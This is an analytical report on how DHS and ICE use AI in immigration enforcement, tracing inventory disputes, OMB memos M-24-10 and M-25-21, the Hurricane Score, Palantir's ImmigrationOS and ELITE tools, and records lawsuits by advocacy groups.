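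Shah wrote that DHS had disclosed almost 200 uses of AI, compared with Hysen's 158. Both numbers come from the same inventory. The totals for each part of the department on its front page add up to 197. Shah's number therefore includes the entries, about a fifth of the total, that DHS had marked as inactive and kept on the list for transparency.

CBP had the most entries, with 75, against 29 for USCIS and 27 for ICE. It also had the most active uses. Immigration Impact, a website of the American Immigration Council, counted 59 at CBP, 23 at ICE and 18 at USCIS.

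Shah objected that DHS had approved or extended tools without proper safeguards, "contrary to requirements", even though the department had found that they affected rights and could be biased. But M-24-10 allowed such tools if the agency applied the minimum practices or OMB gave it more time to do so.

She also complained that DHS had often certified its own compliance instead of using a third party. She was right, but self-certification was not a violation. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* lists independent evaluation among the conditions for deploying a tool, but under M-24-10 the evaluator could work for the same agency. The weakness of that arrangement is clear with the Hurricane Score, because Hysen's team helped run the bias test and Hysen then approved the tool.

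Shah's point about notice is much stronger. She says the inventory entry for the Hurricane Score indicated that DHS would not tell the person scored, or their lawyer, about the output. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI resulted in an adverse decision about them, and Hysen had issued no waivers. His claim of full compliance must therefore depend on something else. DHS may have reasoned that the officer's judgement, not the score, produces the decision, or relied on one of the memo's qualifications for law enforcement. Hysen did not mention notice or appeals in his statement, although JFL had been asking about both since June.

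Shah reported that the inventory had blank fields and contract numbers that did not match any order. Just Security did not check the contract numbers, but it found similar gaps elsewhere. Two of the five tools with extensions lacked required documentation. CBP used the same paragraph to describe the risks of every deployed rights- or safety-impacting tool that had no extension. In it, CBP says that it has found and mitigated risks, and that information about them "may be law enforcement sensitive". CBP used this paragraph even for CBP One, a public app for asylum seekers, although DHS had published a detailed privacy assessment of that app only months earlier.

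Shah also found that DHS had labelled some uses "retired" when it had only decided that they were not AI. Hysen partly confirmed this, writing that earlier inventories had included technologies that "were not actually AI". Removing them could be a proper correction. GAO had examined two cybersecurity entries in the older inventory and found that one was not AI. But the "retired" label can mislead readers, because DHS tells them that inactive entries are "no longer used". Shah gave no example of a tool relabelled this way. She suspected that GOST, a social-media tool listed as retired in 2022, was still in use, but offered no evidence.

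Shah wrote that DHS had built very few of the tools itself, but she gave no count. She also acknowledged that she could not identify the companies behind some programs, because DHS had not consistently listed contract numbers. The extensions support her concern about reliance on vendors, since DHS could not assess those five tools without information from their vendors.

Shah's article also appears to be wrong in describing the RCA as the program that "hosts" the Hurricane Score. In its own 2024 report, JFL had found that the monitoring contractor's case-management software displayed the score, and had only suspected that the RCA fed into the score. Hysen treated them as separate tools, with ICE using the RCA after an arrest and the Hurricane Score after release into monitoring. His list of the score's inputs was incomplete, so some data may pass from one to the other, but that would not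 mean that the RCA hosts the score.

### What happened to the USCIS tools

Shah credited "pressure exerted by national civil rights groups" with ending some of DHS's AI programs. She said DHS had shut down two of them, Asylum Text Analytics and I-539 Approval Prediction, by the end of 2024. DHS's older inventory, archived as *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), still lists Asylum Text Analytics as in operation.

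DHS abandoned the I-539 tool while it was still in development. The tool seems to have been less alarming than its name suggests. DHS described it as a "throughput analysis model" to predict when USCIS would approve an application to extend or change a visa, which sounds like a forecast of processing times, not advice on whether to approve the application.

DHS had also ended Predicted to Naturalize, the tool that JFL feared was screening citizenship applications. According to the archived entry, this happened before the tool was put into operation. It was meant to predict when permanent residents would become eligible for citizenship and to find their current addresses, potentially so that USCIS could write to them. DHS notes that this description comes from earlier inventories. JFL had therefore presented a proposed outreach tool as a working part of the decision process.

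Asylum Text Analytics matters most because USCIS was using it on real applications. Neither DHS's reason for ending it nor the exact date is known. JFL's pressure may have contributed, but M-24-10 is at least as good an explanation, because DHS had to stop using any covered tool that could not meet the deadline. In his statement, Hysen said public interest led to his order on the towers and his explanations of the Hurricane Score and the RCA, but he did not say it led DHS to end any tool. The claim that the campaign ended these programs therefore depends on JFL's own account.

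When Refugees International sued for records about Asylum Text Analytics, it still described the tool as in use. Law360's *Refugees International v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2024) dates the suit to 20 December, four days after DHS published the new inventory. The group wanted to know how DHS had trained the tool and how it affected applicants who had no lawyer or did not speak English.

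A tool similar to Asylum Text Analytics may also have remained in use. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from an immigration-services company, describes a "Sentence Similarity Model" listed in a later inventory. The USCIS directorate that handles asylum uses the model to find similar language across applications, much as Asylum Text Analytics did. It could be the same tool under a new name, a successor or a separate project.

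### Whether human review makes a score harmless

Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about the role of the officer who reads the output. DHS argues that a score does little harm if a person makes the decision. Hysen wrote that policy and training direct ICE officers to treat the Hurricane Score as one of many inputs. For the RCA, a supervisor must also review and approve the officer's decision.

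JFL argues that AI may "heavily influence or justify" decisions that officers formally make themselves. Mao and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. An officer with a large caseload may accept a high score without looking closely at the file, or miss a warning sign after seeing a low score. Just Security called deference to automated outputs "well-documented" and argued that it weakens human review as a safeguard.

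This research is a good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch every error, but it does not show how often ICE officers defer to the Hurricane Score. DHS's answer doesn't show this either, because instructions and training establish only what officers are supposed to do. The score also seems to influence decisions more than Hysen's description implies. According to Just Security's account of the inventory, a higher score means more intensive case management. If so, the score suggests a course of action, even if an officer is free to reject it.

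Hysen's own rulings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that human review determines whether a system is rights-impacting. Officers review the Hurricane Score and agents review the tower alerts, yet he classed only the score as rights-impacting. The better explanation is that the score predicts how a particular person will behave, which an officer cannot easily check, while an agent can look at a tower's image and see whether it shows a person.

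Human control can fail even when officials don't defer to a tool. In a law-review article, Frankel (2026) cites work by Kate Evans, Robert Koulish and Hannah Bloch-Wehba on accusations that ICE manipulated its detention risk tool, the RCA. The tool's history suggests that officials may change a tool whose recommendations they dislike. Human involvement then makes the outcome harsher, and a study that looked only for excessive trust in machines would miss this.

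DHS could measure the score's influence by giving officers the same case files with and without it and comparing their decisions. If the decisions barely differed, Hysen's account would be much more convincing, but that would also raise the question of why ICE needs the score.

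## New rules, Palantir's ImmigrationOS and the pursuit of records

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. M-24-10 stayed in force until OMB replaced it, so Biden's safeguards still applied to DHS for about ten weeks.

Thirteen organisations used that time to ask OMB to keep the safeguards. In a letter of 6 March, published by the ACLU (2025), they argued that much of M-24-10 was based on acts of Congress and on Trump's own earlier policy. EFF and EPIC, which had signed JFL letters in 2024, signed this one, but JFL did not. JFL's reasons are unknown. The letter may not have suited JFL, since it called M-24-10 a "functional, effective compromise" and omitted immigration from its list of the uses the memo covered.

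JFL's director commented on the wider changes in *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025), writing that DHS had "gutted its civil rights office". That office had helped review the department's AI classifications in 2024, but by her own account it had no enforcement powers, so it could not have stopped a tool even before the cuts. She also wrote that DHS had revoked "the only EO addressing civil rights". Trump, not DHS, revoked that order, and it was not the only one, since his own 2020 order, which is still in force, also tells agencies to protect civil rights when they use AI. Her article appeared 18 days after OMB issued the new memo, M-25-21, but does not mention it, and JFL does not appear to have commented on the memo elsewhere.

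### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The memo tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", but it keeps much of the old structure, including the inventories, the Chief AI Officers and the exclusion of national security systems. It merges the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into "high-impact" AI. The test is still whether a tool's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. As before, OMB presumes that certain uses meet the test, and agencies can rebut the presumption.

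Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasised what the two memos have in common. That emphasis is fair for most of the safeguards, but the ones OMB dropped were among those JFL had relied on most.

| Minimum practice | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training | Required | Kept |
| Human oversight and safeguards against serious harm | Required | Kept |
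| Appeal to a human | Required where practicable | Kept |
| Outside feedback | Consultation with affected communities | Feedback from users and the public |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | No explicit requirement |
| Notice to people harmed by an AI-based decision | Required | Dropped |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable | Dropped |

Without notice, the right to appeal is much less useful, because people can't easily contest a score they don't know exists. The rules on bias changed more subtly. According to EconoTimes, impact assessments must still deal with data on protected groups and include plans to address negative effects, but OMB did not repeat its explicit instruction to check for disparities in performance. ICE tested the Hurricane Score for such disparities in 2024, when M-24-10 required it.

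Chief AI Officers can still waive the minimum practices. Agencies must track these waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. But the officers' role has shifted further towards promoting AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

DHS got another year because agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place for high-impact tools or "safely discontinue" those tools.

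### The ImmigrationOS contract

Within about two weeks of the new memo, ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, short for Immigration Lifecycle Operating System. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which archives the contract documents, puts the price at $30 million. ICE added the work to an existing Palantir contract, the one for its Investigative Case Management system. The new platform has three functions:

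- helping ICE select and apprehend people it gives priority for removal, such as "violent criminals", gang members and people who have overstayed visas;
- tracking people who leave the country on their own, or "self-deport", with "near real-time visibility";
- managing the logistics of deportation, for example by matching detainees with available facilities and transport.

According to procurement records described in 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions*, the aim of the changes to ICE's database is "complete target analysis of known populations".

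ICE did not seek competing bids, arguing that the work was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver it. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, question whether this complied with federal competition law. They grant that ICE could point to Palantir's long experience with its systems, but object that an agency's dependence on one supplier cannot by itself justify more dependence. M-25-21 also recommends, but does not require, that agencies promote competition and avoid being locked in to one vendor.

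The contract was to run for two years. *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (Jensen, 2025) reports that Palantir was due to deliver a prototype on 25 September 2025. A month after that date, Palantir, ICE and DHS did not answer Jensen's request for comment. There seems to be no public confirmation that Palantir delivered the prototype, or that ICE uses a finished product called ImmigrationOS.

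### ELITE and the part played by AI

ICE uses another Palantir tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which 404 Media revealed in January 2026 using a leaked user guide. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets. Officers can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for their current address.

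An ICE deportation officer, identified only as JB, explained in an Oregon court case how officers use the map. JB compared it to Google Maps and said that officers look for places with a dense population of targets, rather than going to a house with a single pin and perhaps a 10 percent chance that the person lives there.

This closely resembles the first function of ImmigrationOS, and ELITE could be part of that platform, an early version of it or a separate product. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues call the contractual relationship "unresolved". Palantir has therefore given ICE a working targeting tool, but it may not have delivered what ICE ordered in April 2025.

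The publicity about these systems suggests more use of AI than the evidence shows. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ELITE uses generative AI to help officers extract information from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. It is not clear whether AI also produces the address scores or helps to draw the map. The published descriptions of ImmigrationOS do not show that it uses AI to track departures or plan deportations, since ordinary database software could do both. M-25-21 would not apply to those functions if they do not use or rely on AI, however much harm they might do.

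ELITE reportedly uses addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services. In January 2026, Medicaid officials improperly gave immigration officials data about millions of people, and ICE passed it on to Palantir, according to court filings described in Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). A judge had allowed health officials to share only certain details. More than 20 Democratic attorneys general disclosed the transfers in July, in their suit against the administration over the sharing of Medicaid data.

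Privacy law might give people protections that M-25-21 does not. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point to a federal statute on computer matching that requires an agency to notify people and let them verify the data before it acts against them. The statute also requires a formal agreement between the agencies that share the data. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether ELITE is a "matching program" as the statute defines it, and they found no public record of such an agreement.

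### Palantir's defence and Rivera's answer

Palantir explained the project to its staff in an internal document, which 404 Media published in full in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. In late 2022 ICE had replaced FALCON, a Palantir platform with almost 3,700 active users, with its own system, RAVEn. According to Palantir, few investigators adopted RAVEn, and by early 2025 ICE wanted commercial software again. Palantir built a first prototype in three weeks, then agreed to about six months of further work.

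Palantir argued that better software would make enforcement more accurate and help protect immigrants' legal rights. It said that ICE's data was fragmented and sometimes wrong, and that agencies could duplicate each other's operations or respond disproportionately if they did not share information. The new system would update records almost immediately, including when a person's immigration status changed in their favour. Palantir also said it was helping ICE update its privacy documents. It acknowledged that there would be "failures in the removal operations process" and that it could not address many of the risks.

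Laura Rivera, a lawyer at JFL, replied that Palantir's talk of fair treatment "inverts the reality unfolding before us". She cited the arrest of a Columbia University student, a permanent resident, at his citizenship interview, and the deportation of a Maryland father to a foreign prison although courts had decided that he could stay. She said Palantir was supplying tools for mass surveillance "not only of immigrants, but of all of us".

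Neither example shows that Palantir's software caused the harm, and a reliable record of a court's protection might even help prevent a wrongful deportation. But the student's arrest exposes a weakness in Palantir's argument, because accurate data makes it easier to find someone whom the government has deliberately chosen to target. Palantir's defence therefore depends partly on whom ICE decides to pursue. According to the internal document, the first prototype focused on people with final removal orders and was meant to help officers concentrate on "the most serious criminals". ICE's contract also gives priority to people who have overstayed their visas, including some with neither a criminal record nor a removal order.

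Palantir also denied press reports that it was building a "master database" on immigrants for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In a May 2025 blog post, it described itself as a "data processor" whose customers use its tools on their own data. The description addresses who controls the data, but not whether combining it lets ICE find people more easily. JFL sought the contracts and technical documents, which would help settle what Palantir built.

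### JFL asks for the records

In August 2025, JFL filed FOIA requests about Palantir's work under the second Trump administration, including ImmigrationOS. It had good reason to think they could produce useful evidence, though perhaps years late. Its 2019 effort to obtain Palantir records had already produced internal documents on ICE's investigative branch covering 2014 to 2022.

On 22 September 2025, the Guardian reported on internal ICE documents, apparently from that release. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the report, investigators had used Palantir's products to follow air travel, analyse scans of driver's licences and locate people through mobile-phone records. Until 2022, they also used FALCON to locate agents and targets during operations, share information from encounters in real time, and search government and commercial databases. Jensen adds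 that agents analysed student-visa records.

These documents show that ICE was using Palantir to combine several kinds of personal data long before ImmigrationOS. They don't show how the new platform works, and most of the practices they describe don't depend on AI. Hannah Lucal, a policy adviser at JFL, told Jensen that Palantir had been "integral" to building profiles of people for arrest and deportation. The documents support her statement as it applies to the earlier tools.

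The Center for Constitutional Rights' *ICE and CBP Surveillance Tech FOIA* (2025) describes a suit filed for JFL in New York on 30 October that year, seeking records on contracts with two other surveillance companies, Cellebrite and Paragon.

JFL sued ICE and DHS over the Palantir records on 4 June 2026, the day that 404 Media reported the complaint. According to the complaint, the records would show how the agencies used Palantir's products to "centralize, analyze, and visualize data" about people and their social relationships, and to pick targets for immigration raids. JFL wants:

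- unredacted communications between ICE and Palantir about ImmigrationOS and other tools;
- communications between ICE and DOGE about the systems;
- agreements between ICE, DOGE and other agencies;
- the Palantir contracts;
- ICE's presentations on the systems and its training material on ImmigrationOS.

The contracts could show how ELITE relates to ImmigrationOS, and the agreements could show whether ICE had authority to use other agencies' data. Training material could reveal whether ICE tells officers to check an address before acting on it. But the list includes no accuracy tests or error rates, so even full disclosure might not show how often the tools send officers to the wrong home.

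The suit still appears to be pending, with no reported ruling or release of records. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) had filed a similar suit in April against five agencies, including ICE and DHS, and lists that case as open.

### How DHS classifies the Palantir tools

While JFL waited for records, DHS published its next annual inventory on 28 January 2026, the first to name Palantir. FedScoop counted just over 200 active uses, about 37 percent more than in July 2025. ICE had added 25, of which three were Palantir products: a set of coding assistants, a tool that uses language models to sort incoming tips, and ELITE. ImmigrationOS was not among those three. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

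DHS classed 51 of the active uses as high-impact. It classed another 46, including ELITE, as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", so ELITE did not need to meet the minimum practices. DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. It also says officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

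M-25-21 gives DHS some support, because it applies to the functions of a system that use or rely on AI, not to the whole system. If AI only copies addresses out of warrants, and officers check them, that function is harder to call high-impact than ELITE as a whole. But the map may rely on those addresses, and the officer's testimony in Oregon suggests that the map can determine where ICE goes, which matters to everyone in the neighbourhood. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* also quotes DHS's own inventory, in which the tool's purpose is to "build usable enforcement leads", and a lead is more than an address in a standard format.

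To settle whether its classification is right, DHS would have to disclose how many of the addresses on the map come from the AI and how often officers act on those addresses without other evidence. Until it does, the classification is doubtful but not clearly wrong.

Froude (2026) argues more broadly in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that DHS misuses the words "principal basis" to exclude any tool whose output a human reviews. In the dispute over CBP's surveillance towers, which DHS still does not class as high-impact, she also makes the good point that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so they depend on the towers' alerts to know where to go.

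### The April 2026 deadline

Immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a high-impact app, to compare people's faces and fingerprints with government records. ICE had been using the app since May 2025, but as of January it had not finished the impact assessment, set up an appeal process or established a fail-safe against serious harm.

DHS published its next update in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had by then generally filled in the sections on safeguards. DHS may have put the safeguards in place by 3 April and reported them late, so the delay does not prove that it kept using non-compliant tools. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. For Mobile Fortify, DHS states in the update that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established"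 but gives no results, according to EconoTimes. ICE does not test the app's matching models itself, because CBP operates them.

Several other changes made the inventory less informative. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its entries on safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" status, although it had been operating since September 2025, and also deleted the safeguard entries. Under M-25-21, limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so this kind of change can remove those requirements without a waiver. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said that "the file gets thinner" when DHS decides a system is less risky than it had thought.

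The update also showed that ICE had retired the Hurricane Score, an important development for JFL. ICE had used the score since February 2019, and DHS did not explain the decision to retire it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. The April deadline or years of criticism may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

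### The autumn criticism and DHS's new directive

Whether DHS complies with M-25-21's transparency rules depends partly on what counts as transparency. GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards, and argued that the public could not use the inventory to assess the risks of particular tools. These findings can both be true, because an agency can fill in every field and still disclose very little. EconoTimes also reports that an earlier audit by DHS's inspector general found 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that it had left off the public one without formal justification. The audit supports JFL's old complaint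 about missing tools much more strongly than the programs JFL had seen disappear from a website.

DHS also changed its own AI policy with a revised directive that took effect in September 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The directive keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, similar to the promise in DHS's 2023 policy. But it lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans. Bowman objected that the officer could do this without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without an expiry date.

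Any waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the officer should not be able to use one to avoid M-25-21's requirements. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, of the Brennan Center, doubted that this would limit the officer much, because a capable officer could explain away any conflict. The ban on improper mass monitoring looks especially vulnerable to waiver, since it is DHS's own rule and not one of M-25-21's minimum practices.

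The ban could soon matter in practice. In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and try to identify crime and fraud before they happen. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, was subject to governance and reporting requirements. The spokesperson said that if the contractor used AI, ICE would assess whether that use was consistent with the new directive.
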